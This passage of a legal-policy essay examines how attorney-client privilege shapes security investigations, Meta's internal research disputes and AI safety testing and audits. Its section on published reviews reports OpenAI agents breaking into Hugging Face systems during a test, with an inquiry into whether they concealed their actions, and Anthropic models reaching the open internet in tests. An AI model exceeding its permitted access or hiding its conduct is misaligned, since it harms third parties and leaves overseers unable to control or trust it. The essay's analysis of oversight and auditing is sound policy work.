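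*LifeLabs* would be a close precedent if a hospital's chatbot leaked patients' records. It would matter much less to a review of whether the chatbot gives bad advice, unless some law required the developer to report such advice. Even when no lawsuit is expected, Ontario courts may protect a specialist's exchanges with a lawyer, but only if the specialist's role is essential to the lawyer-client relationship, a condition similar to the one in *Kovel*.

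### One review under four systems

Suppose a developer plans to launch its medicines chatbot in six months. Its outside law firm, whose lawyers are qualified in each place, hires a specialist to test whether the chatbot meets the developer's legal duties. Nobody has complained or threatened to sue. The specialist reports to the firm, which then advises the developer. The results would probably be as follows:

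| System | Specialist's report to the law firm | Law firm's advice to the developer | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Privileged if legal advice was the dominant purpose | Privileged | The developer announces the review as a way to improve safety, or lets a regulator shape it |
| England | Generally not privileged | Privileged if it goes to the people authorized to receive it | A prosecution or lawsuit comes into reasonable contemplation before the testing starts |
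| European Commission investigations | Uncertain; doubtful if engineers will also use it | Privileged if given for the developer's rights of defense | An in-house lawyer gives the advice instead of the outside firm |
| Ontario | Possibly privileged if the specialist was essential to the legal advice | Privileged | A law requires the developer to investigate and report the same facts |

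## What lawyers' control did to security investigations and to research at Meta

After a court orders one consultant's report disclosed, careful lawyers change their instructions to the next consultant. Court opinions record few of these instructions, so the best account of them comes from interviews. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. At least some took place in January 2022, about a year and a half after Capital One lost its dispute over the Mandiant report.

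The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Schwarcz and colleagues trace this partly to insurers. The first breaches that companies had to report mostly exposed personal data and led to expensive lawsuits, so insurers brought lawyers in early. They kept doing this for ransomware attacks, where lawsuits are less common. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest, more cynically, that the emphasis on secrecy helps lawyers keep control of the work.

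### What lawyers told investigators, and why

Lawyers frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's security. This makes sense after *Clark Hill*, where such recommendations counted against the claim to privilege. Some courts are more lenient. In 2021 a federal court in Maryland treated a report on a breach at Marriott as privileged even though it included recommendations. But a lawyer can't know which approach a judge will take, so leaving recommendations out is safer. The client then learns how the intruder got in, but has to work out the repairs itself or pay someone else to.

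Lawyers also restrict direct contact between investigators and the client's staff, because it can weaken a claim of privilege. In 2021, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to protect a report on a breach at Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, partly because the security firm had worked "alongside Rutter's IT personnel", met the company many times and given it the report directly. Sending every question through a lawyer avoids such contact, but it slows the investigation, and details may get lost. One investigator described working for a company whose lawyer specialized in real estate and knew nothing about payment card standards, whereas talking to an IT person let the investigator "pick up minor details".

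The practice of hiring investigators who barely know the client's network comes most directly from *Capital One*, where the bank lost its claim because it already had a standing contract with Mandiant. Courts disagree on this point too. In 2019 an Idaho court protected a forensic firm's communications even though the firm had worked for the client, New Albertson's, before the breach, because outside lawyers had hired it again afterwards. A company that brings in a new firm to be safe loses time, since the firm has to learn the network while the intruder may still be inside.

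Because wide circulation had counted against Capital One and Clark Hill, lawyers began showing the findings to fewer people. Those left out may include the staff who have to secure the network. Lawyers also routinely refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing because they fear waiving protection. An insurer sees breaches at many companies and could work out which defenses fail most often, but only if its customers tell it what went wrong.

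Some of the changes are harmless. One lawyer said that after *Capital One*, the law firm sometimes paid the forensic team with the client's money instead of having the client pay directly.

The most drastic instruction is to write no final report. This protects the client even if every claim to privilege fails, because an opponent can't obtain a report that doesn't exist. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers increasingly give this instruction and that *Capital One* sped up the trend. They also found that the instruction is especially common when the findings suggest that the client's security was already poor. Companies with poor security may therefore be more likely to lack a written report of what they need to fix.

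Lawyers who run other internal investigations often report orally too. That may be enough when the main finding is that an executive probably paid a bribe. But a breach investigation may produce a list of compromised accounts, faulty settings and machines to rebuild that is too long to remember. Without a written report, the company may be unable to check a year later whether it fixed them all. Its opponents can still question employees about the facts under *Upjohn*, but an employee who never saw a written account may honestly remember very little.

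### How much the interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to discover practices that companies try to keep out of court files, but a poor way to measure the damage. Sixty people can confirm that a practice exists, but not how often it occurs across thousands of breaches. The people interviewed also have their own interests. An investigator whose report a lawyer canceled is likely to think the report would have been useful, and the lawyer is likely to think it would mainly have helped the plaintiffs.

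To measure how much the lack of a full report weakens a company's security, a researcher would have to compare later breaches at companies that received full reports with those at similar companies that did not. The comparison could still mislead, because companies with poor security are more likely both to go without a full report and to suffer another breach.

In their abstract, Schwarcz and colleagues write that the practices "may impair" a company's ability to learn from an attack. This fits the evidence better than the stronger conclusion in their introduction, that lawyers who stop investigators from writing reports "dramatically impair" the prevention of future attacks.

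They also found only "limited evidence" that worries about confidentiality significantly affect security work done before a breach. This matters for AI because red teaming before a model's release is also preventive work. One possible reason for the finding is that the law on preventive work is fairly clear. Schwarcz and colleagues read it as leaving most such work open to discovery, so lawyers have little to gain by rearranging it. AI developers may see their own position differently. DLA Piper already sells testing "under privilege", and a developer that believes this testing will be privileged has a reason to accept restrictions on its testers long before anybody sues.

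### Would companies test less without protection?

A serious counterargument is that a company that expects its opponents to read every frank assessment of its weaknesses may order fewer assessments. In *The Cybersecurity Privilege* (2016), Kosseff, who taught cybersecurity law at the U.S. Naval Academy, argued that American evidence law was having this effect. He pointed out that security experts need broad access to a company's systems and often write candidly about what they find. He considered hiring them through lawyers only a partial solution, because existing protections fit preventive work badly. If protection depends on having a legal problem, a company has less reason to look for weaknesses before one arises.

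Kosseff proposed a separate privilege for cybersecurity professionals that would apply without a lawyer's involvement. Federal courts could create it under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as they did for psychotherapists, or legislators could enact it. He acknowledged that courts are reluctant to create new privileges because they presume that people have a general duty to give evidence.

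It is less clear that the lack of a privilege discouraged companies from buying security services. Kosseff himself cites an estimate that the cybersecurity industry would take in $75.4 billion in 2015 and $170 billion in 2020. Companies were evidently buying a great deal without a privilege, though they might have bought even more with one. The finding of limited effects before a breach also counts against his claim, because he expected the most harm to preventive work.

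The fear of disclosure seems to have a clearer effect on what companies write down than on whether they investigate. The companies whose lawyers canceled reports still investigated their breaches. Privilege might have protected those reports, but it was too uncertain to rely on. A firmer privilege might lead companies to write the reports again, though it would also make it harder for plaintiffs to learn what the companies knew.

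To address both problems, Schwarcz and colleagues would protect material produced in response to an attack even if no lawyer was involved, and would limit the use of later repairs as evidence. In return, a company that suffers an attack would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then talk to the company's engineers and put recommendations in writing without endangering its legal position. Plaintiffs and regulators would get an account of the attack whether or not the company's lawyers had drafted the right contract.

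This is better for the public than protection alone, but a lot depends on what a company would have to disclose. If the list covered only logs, an opponent might need an expensive expert to interpret them. If it covered the investigators' conclusions about who was at fault, companies would still have a reason to keep those conclusions vague.

The proposal by Schwarcz and colleagues is also narrower than Kosseff's, because it covers only the response to an attack, while Kosseff wanted to protect preventive work as well. Applied to AI, it would cover the investigation of a harmful answer that a chatbot had already given to a patient, and Kosseff's could also cover tests before release. If a legislature protected those tests without requiring any disclosure, a patient might never learn that the developer had known of the danger.

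### Meta's researchers and the crime-fraud exception

Lawyers can also influence research by a company's own staff. The District of Columbia sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents during discovery and later demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. They were exchanges among Meta's researchers between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

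Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025. In two of them, researchers passed on advice from lawyers to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because the lawyers worried that government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because it could hurt Meta in lawsuits. The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation that the researchers had planned to give Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

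Williams assumed the documents were privileged and considered whether Meta had lost that privilege. The District argued that Meta had waived it, partly because an executive had publicly denied in 2021 that the company buried research it disliked. Williams disagreed, because the executive had not revealed any legal advice and the District did not claim that he had spoken to gain an advantage in a lawsuit. An AI developer could therefore probably deny publicly that it hides safety findings and still keep privilege over what its lawyers said about them.

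The District won on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover legal advice sought to further a crime or fraud. It had to show probable cause that Meta had consulted its lawyers for that purpose and that their services had been misused. Williams followed earlier decisions that extend the exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research in order to reduce the company's liability while it was being sued. Williams found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had done so.

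Meta asked her to reconsider, and she refused in January 2026. Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, quotes her as saying Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the documents. Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, reports that she also refused to let Meta appeal immediately and told it to hand over the documents by January 12.

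#### Two California courts disagree

A federal court in California rejected the crime-fraud argument that same day (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*), and a California state court rejected it three days later. Both courts were considering the same documents as Williams. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes both rulings. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed the brief in support of Meta, so its account is partisan.

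According to the brief, Williams had declined to consider the employees' sworn statements that nobody had destroyed evidence, but the federal court had them. It found no irreversible change to the research because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state court held that a lawyer may give privileged advice about what a company studies next, how it describes the results and whether it publishes them. That advice stays privileged as long as the company does not destroy the research or conceal it in litigation.

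The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that Williams's reasoning would expose routine legal work. Lawyers often review drafts and ask staff not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion. Such advice can make a lawsuit harder to win without hiding anything. This is a strong objection to using "obfuscate" as the test, since the word could cover almost any advice about legal risk. It is a weaker defense of the advice Williams described, because removing a finding to keep an investigator from using it does not make the research more accurate.

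The District of Columbia's highest court declined to overturn Williams's orders on July 16, 2026. Meta had asked for a writ of mandamus, the same unusual remedy that FirstEnergy obtained. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they could grant it only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. Varona (2026), in *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*, also reports that Meta failed to show a "clear and indisputable" right to relief. The denial doesn't mean that the appeals judges would have ruled as Williams did.

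#### What reached the decision-makers

A later ruling in the California federal litigation suggests a compromise in which opponents can see how a document changed without reading the lawyers' advice. Meta's in-house lawyers had urged the company to alter a slide deck, and several state attorneys general wanted to see the lawyers' messages. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Peter Kang again refused to apply the crime-fraud exception but ordered Meta to produce additional versions of the deck.

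That compromise helps an opponent in court, but not an executive who saw only the edited version. At a federal trial in August 2026, states suing Meta said that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenage safety before showing it to the chief executive, to reduce "litigation exposure risk". The chief executive answered that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. If the states' account is right, concern about lawsuits kept information about Instagram's risks from the person who runs it.

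In September a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims over 300 documents again. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* that the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats are not evidence that Meta wrongly withheld any particular document, and the judge's order did not reject Meta's claims. According to Law360 Pulse's *Meta's In-House Legal Moves Blur Line Between Risk, Error*, Meta reached a $17 billion settlement of claims that its content harmed children.

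### Which effects would matter for AI testing

Schwarcz and colleagues studied security breaches, and the Meta documents concerned social media, so what follows for AI testing is inference.

Limits on contact between the specialist and the engineers would probably do the most harm. Suppose a specialist finds that the medicines chatbot recommends a lethal dose when a patient mentions two particular drugs and then insists on a quick answer. To fix this, the engineers need the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts. They will also want to ask the specialist whether the failure still occurs with other drugs or a calmer patient. If the law firm tells them only that some dosage answers are unsafe, they may block the most obvious question and leave the rest of the problem unfixed.

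After a data breach, a company's own staff can usually examine the same servers and logs as the investigators. But a red-team finding may exist only in the specialist's file, because nobody else knows which prompts to try. Withholding that file from the engineers could therefore do more harm than withholding a breach report.

A missing written report would matter most later, because developers replace their models often and a repair that worked in one version can fail in the next. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the old prompts, but only if somebody kept them. Without those prompts, independent auditors would also have difficulty checking whether the developer had fixed a known failure.

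A rule against recommendations would matter less where engineers know the system well, since they may be able to design their own repair once they have the prompts and replies. A small company that uses another developer's model might have no such engineers. DLA Piper offers to repair a chatbot as well as test it, which suggests that lawyers in this field don't always forbid recommendations.

A specialist who is new to a model could even be useful, because someone who has tested it for years may keep trying the same attacks and miss others that a newcomer would think of. That advantage would matter less after a serious failure, when the developer needs a quick explanation.

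If a family has already sued a developer and the developer's lawyers tell a specialist to delete the lethal-dose finding, a judge who followed Williams's ruling on Meta could order the developer to disclose that advice. The California courts would probably protect the advice if the original finding still existed and the developer did not conceal it in the lawsuit. So the developer has a legal reason to keep the specialist's first draft, even if the lawyers ask for a different final version. The engineers could also work from that draft if the lawyers let them see it.

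If the lawyers advise against running the test, neither version exists, and the engineers still don't know how the chatbot answers suicidal patients. The California state court's reasoning would seem to protect that advice, because it covers advice about future research. A plaintiff could point out that the developer never ran the test, but could not read the lawyers' reasons.

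## Safety reviews that must be published or shown to regulators

Some safety reviews are useful only if people outside the company can read them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. On July 29 it added that the research organizations METR and Redwood Research were helping to assess how the models had behaved.

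The results came out on August 26. Fortune (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to do.

### What OpenAI let the reviewers see and publish

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its review in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

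OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. The reviewers took a random sample of the agents' messages and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that wrote them. They concluded that most of the activity related to the attack was missing, and said so in their draft. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the reviewers had roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back to study about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final set covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

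METR does not claim that the draft changed OpenAI's mind, but a company has good reason to fill a gap that reviewers are about to describe in public. A specialist working for the company's lawyers can complain about missing records only to those lawyers.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions, including the order of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents had concealed what they were doing. The review did not cover how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would help, which are probably the answers a plaintiff would most want. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine root causes and proposed fixes too, which could take weeks or months, although a narrower first inquiry can establish basic facts sooner.

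OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work and tell readers whether the redactions mattered. METR stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

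After OpenAI commented on the drafts, the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Reviewers who take no fee can therefore still have a reason to soften their criticism.

#### Did anyone reserve privilege?

In METR's account of the terms, OpenAI deals with the reviewers directly, with no mention of a law firm or a reservation of privilege. OpenAI's right to redact protected its trade secrets from competitors, but even confidential documents are open to discovery, where a judge can limit who sees them. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI would therefore probably have to hand over the private version, the drafts and its own comments on them.

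OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. In the introduction to its technical report, OpenAI calls CrowdStrike an external adviser and does not say whether lawyers hired it. Even if they did, an opponent could cite the July 21 announcement, in which OpenAI promised to publish a report on what it had learned. Medibank and Optus made similar announcements about their reviews and lost their claims to privilege in Australia. OpenAI would have a better claim over a separate inquiry for its lawyers, if one existed and did not contribute to the published report.

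*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats the review as a sign of how little authority outside auditors have, citing the three investigators, the six days, the agreed questions and the right to redact. The criticisms are fair, since OpenAI chose both the reviewers and the limits. But the published report describes those limits, so readers can decide how much to rely on it. A company that withholds its specialist's report as privileged doesn't have to explain what the specialist couldn't see.

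### An auditor for outsiders and an expert for the lawyer

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to offer its patients the medicines chatbot. The developer's law firm has a specialist's report that found few problems, but the hospital has no reason to trust the report unless it, or someone it trusts, can read it. Privilege depends on keeping the findings confidential, so if the developer shows the hospital the report, the privilege is probably lost, and a patient who sues can ask for the report too.

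An independent auditor could fill that role. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts check what leading AI developers claim about safety and security, using deep access to non-public information. They want auditors free from commercial or political influence. Their requirements are quite different from the terms on which a lawyer would normally hire a specialist:

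| | Auditor proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Specialist retained by the company's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the work | Users, investors, insurers and policymakers | The lawyer who is advising the company |
| Who chooses the methods | The auditor, who can also adjust the scope as issues emerge | The specialist, within the lawyer's instructions |
| Financial ties | The auditor must disclose them and wait before moving to or from the industry | Usually private |
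| Contract | Standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor | Terms negotiated for the engagement |
| Who reads the full report | The board, executives and sometimes regulators | The lawyer and the few people who need the legal advice |
| What the public sees | A summary or redacted report covering scope, conclusions and reasoning | Usually nothing |

The Kovel arrangement protects a specialist's communications because the specialist is helping a lawyer advise a client. A specialist in this role can be honest and highly skilled, but has a different job from an auditor who owes a duty to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), when it refused to give accountants who audit public companies a work-product protection like the one lawyers have. It contrasted the lawyer, the client's confidential adviser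 and advocate, with the auditor, a "public watchdog".

Independent auditors also keep some information confidential. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies must protect some technical details, so the public would often get only a summary. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can rely on experts' judgment without seeing the reasoning behind it. She was one of the Hugging Face reviewers but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If so, readers need the evidence as well as the conclusion, because another expert might interpret the evidence differently.

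METR published its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgment.

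### Evaluators inside the company still can't see privileged files

Anthropic gave outsiders more access than the Hugging Face review did. In September 2026 it signed an agreement, with a first term of eight weeks, for METR to investigate several incidents in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it.

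A month later Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

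According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. But legally privileged information, customer data and model architecture remain off limits.

The exclusion makes legal sense, because showing METR a privileged report would probably waive the privilege. It also means that how a company hires its red-teamers can affect what an embedded evaluator learns. METR could presumably read the results of a test commissioned by Anthropic's safety team, but if a law firm commissions the same test and the company claims privilege, METR may not learn that the test took place. Nothing Reuters reports suggests that Anthropic uses lawyers this way, but an agreement with this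 exclusion would allow it.

A company could reduce the problem by giving an evaluator such as METR a list of the safety tests it is withholding as privileged, with the date and general subject of each. Litigants already have to describe withheld documents this way. METR could then publish the number of withheld tests and ask its own questions about the same models. The company would reveal that its lawyers were worried about, say, advice to suicidal users, but not the test results.

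According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first round of embedded evaluations. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learned in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish the finding some other way. OpenAI's lawyers will have reason to be careful about such attestations, since a plaintiff could quote them. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so.

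An outsider who can't get the company's file may be able to repeat some of its tests. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, asking it more questions and having more computing power. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had a simulated auditor estimate how differently each one treated two groups. More questions and more computing power helped the auditor more than seeing inside the model did.

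In a second experiment, the simulated auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or its answer to a different one. Access to the model's internal workings was decisive. The results may not carry over to large systems, because the models were small and the auditors were simulated. But they suggest that a job applicant's expert could test a hiring tool for bias through its public interface, without the developer's privileged report. The expert would have more trouble telling whether the developer had doctored the answers.

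### What current laws require developers to show

The Hugging Face reports were largely voluntary. California's SB 53, the state's main law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, so it did not require the break-in to be reported.

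SB 53 also requires large developers, when they release a new model, to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to one patient falls well below that threshold.

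The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Privilege is not on this list. Privilege usually allows a client to withhold material but does not require it to, which would weaken a company's argument that it must redact privileged material to comply with other laws.

A developer can't satisfy SB 53 by pointing to a report that it refuses to disclose. But the law requires summaries of assessments that the developer made under its published safety framework. If the developer's lawyers commission another assessment outside that framework, the developer can argue that it doesn't have to mention the results.

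That argument becomes risky if the two assessments disagree. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer that claims good faith may have to reveal what it knew. OpenAI lost privilege over some lawyers' communications in a copyright suit for a similar reason.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the California law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A specialist hired by a law firm would rarely finish a report in that time. The developer can report the facts without disclosing its lawyers' documents. But *Upjohn* and *LifeLabs* suggest that it can't avoid reporting those facts by giving them to its lawyers first.

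Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires the developers it covers to get independent audits from 2028. A privileged report is poorly suited to meeting that requirement. A specialist who takes instructions from the company's lawyers is hard to describe as independent. An audit required by law would also exist even if nobody had sued, which rules out work-product protection under the test Capital One failed. In *Kellogg*, the court extended attorney-client privilege to an investigation that regulations required, but the company wanted legal advice from that investigation. An independent auditor has to reach its own conclusions for other people to use.

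A developer might instead have its lawyers hire a specialist to test the model as the auditor is likely to, so that the lawyers could advise on whether the developer would pass. This rehearsal has a real legal purpose, although the results would still face the objection in *Ackert* that the specialist was supplying new information. If the auditor later asked about earlier tests, the developer would have to share the results or refuse. If the auditor can report the refusal, readers get some warning.

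The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. For the riskiest models, the documentation must include evaluation results and, where applicable, a detailed description of internal or external adversarial testing, including red teaming. The Commission can request further information under Article 91, and it can fine providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

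Article 91 does not mention privilege. The Commission's narrower privilege rules from competition cases may apply, but they would do little to protect test results that the Act requires the developer to record. A developer could try to keep its lawyers' analysis of those results out of the file. If it had tested the model only through its lawyers, it would have to either give the Commission those results or run the tests again.

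### Giving a privileged report to a regulator

Suppose a federal agency investigating the medicines chatbot asks for the specialist's privileged report. The developer wants to give the report to the agency but still withhold it from patients who sue, an arrangement lawyers call selective waiver.

In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), the Eighth Circuit considered a report by Diversified's law firm on whether the company had bribed its customers' purchasing agents. Diversified had given the report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under subpoena, and a customer suing Diversified then asked for it too. The full court held that Diversified had waived the privilege only for the SEC, because a broader waiver might discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate their own conduct.

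Most other federal appeals courts have rejected this view. In *In re Qwest Communications International* (2006), Qwest, a telephone company, had given the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of protected documents under written confidentiality agreements. Shareholders suing Qwest asked for the same pages. The Tenth Circuit refused to recognize selective waiver for either attorney-client privilege or work product. It saw little evidence that companies needed such a rule to cooperate, since Qwest had cooperated without being sure the rule would apply. The agreements also left the agencies considerable freedom to use and share the documents.

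The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *In re Pacific Pictures Corp.* (2012), which grew out of a dispute between DC Comics and the heirs of Superman's creators over the rights to the character. A lawyer for the heirs gave privileged documents to federal prosecutors, who promised in writing to keep them from outsiders. The court held that this promise did not preserve the privilege against DC Comics. It reasoned that the privilege exists to encourage clients to be candid with their lawyers, and that letting clients share those communications with the government without losing the privilege does little to encourage candor.

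The Ninth Circuit treated the disclosure as voluntary because the lawyer had invited the prosecutors' subpoena and had not objected on grounds of privilege. A developer that receives a demand for a privileged report should object and hand over the report only if a court orders it. The developer would then have a much better argument that it had not waived privilege, though it would look less cooperative.

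Work-product protection is a little harder to waive. The Second Circuit held in *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993) that a fund had waived the protection by voluntarily giving a legal memorandum to the SEC. But it left open the possibility that the protection would survive disclosure under a confidentiality agreement, or to an agency whose interests match the company's. Unlike the financial auditor in *FirstEnergy*, an agency investigating the chatbot is more like an adversary.

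Congress has provided that a bank does not waive privilege against other parties by giving a document to its federal regulator. A similar clause in an AI law would let a regulator read a specialist's privileged report without making it available to plaintiffs. The regulator could then order a repair before more patients were harmed. But patients who had already been harmed would still not see the report, and the public would have to trust the regulator to act on it.

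### How Rule 502 treats a favorable summary

Even when a disclosure waives protection for one document, the company may be able to keep related documents secret, because Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how far the waiver extends. Suppose the developer's lawyers have a privileged report whose two main findings are that the chatbot warned patients about dangerous drug combinations in 98% of trials and that it often got children's doses wrong. The developer wants to publish the first finding.

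If the developer puts a summary of that finding in a court filing or a submission to a federal agency, Rule 502(a) applies. Because the developer plainly meant to disclose the summary, the waiver would extend to the undisclosed results if they concern the same subject and ought in fairness to be considered together with the summary. The developer would argue that drug combinations and children's doses are different subjects, while the patient's lawyers would describe the subject as the safety of the chatbot's advice.

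Fairness would probably depend on how the developer used the summary. The committee that drafted the rule wanted the broader waiver only for unusual cases, where a party presents protected material selectively and misleadingly to an opponent's disadvantage. If the developer tells a jury that the 98% figure proves the chatbot is safe, the judge has good reason to order the developer to disclose the children's results. The judge has less reason to do so if the developer sent the summary to an agency and never mentions it in court.

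Rule 502(a) does not apply when the developer publishes the summary on its website, because the rule covers only disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal offices and agencies. Older case law applies instead. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a defense lawyer had published a book about his client's trial that described some of their privileged conversations. The Second Circuit held that the client had waived privilege only for what the book disclosed, because he had not used the disclosed conversations against his opponent in court. A court that followed this decision might let the developer advertise its 98% while withholding the children's results, which would be bad for a parent who relied on the advertisement.

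A submission to a state agency also falls outside Rule 502(a), so a developer that sends a summary to California officials would have to consider the state's waiver law. The developer can't solve the problem by contract either. Under Rule 502(e), an agreement about the effect of disclosure in a federal proceeding binds only the parties to it unless a court includes it in an order. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator also can't stop a patient from arguing that the developer waived its privilege.

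Rule 502(d) lets a federal judge order that disclosure connected with the case before the court does not waive privilege or work-product protection, and the order binds other federal and state courts too. This helps a developer that has to hand over thousands of files in a lawsuit, but not one that publishes a summary before anyone has sued.

The developer would be safer if it hired another specialist under an ordinary contract to do the tests it plans to publish, and based the summary only on that work. A patient would then have less reason to claim that the summary had waived privilege over the lawyers' report. But the developer would still know about the children's doses, so a summary suggesting that the chatbot was safe for children would be just as misleading.

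## Which terms of engagement make the protection likely to hold

Suppose a developer is close to releasing a model that ranks job applicants for employers and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). The developer has published a safety policy promising to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before release. Its law firm wants to hire one outside specialist to help it decide whether the hiring model breaks antidiscrimination law, and another to help it decide whether the frontier model meets the developer's own safety commitments. Nobody has complained about either product.

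The law firm could use almost the same engagement letter for both, but the developer would probably have a much stronger claim to privilege over the work on the hiring model. The main court decisions on outside experts help explain why.

### The decisions side by side

A dash marks a point that had no known bearing on the ruling.

| Dispute | Who hired the expert | Contract already in place? | Did the work differ from ordinary business work? | Separate business inquiry? | Who received the results | Result |
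|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesco | General counsel | – | Yes: the lawyers' own investigation | Yes, for the card industry | The lawyers | Protected |
| Target | Outside lawyers | – | Yes: informing lawyers, not repairs | Yes, and the banks got its report | The lawyers and their task force | Mostly protected |
| Experian | Outside lawyers | An earlier job, according to the plaintiffs | The judge thought so but did not say how | An internal response team, but no known report | Lawyers; a redacted copy to a client's lawyers | Protected |
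| Premera | The company; lawyers took over later | Yes | No | No | Outside lawyers | Disclosed |
| Dominion Dental | The company and outside lawyers | Yes | Hardly | None proved | Not shown to exclude the response team | Disclosed |
| Capital One (Mandiant) | The company and outside lawyers | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but its report was short | Lawyers, board, about 50 employees, regulators, auditor | Disclosed |
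| Capital One (PwC) | Board and general counsel | None for finding the cause of a breach | Yes: directors' duties and an opinion for the lawsuits | Yes, Mandiant's | More than 150 employees, regulators, auditor, mostly under limits | Protected |
| Clark Hill | Outside lawyers | No | No: it replaced the usual vendor's work | Claimed but not proved | Lawyers, firm leaders, IT staff, FBI | Disclosed |
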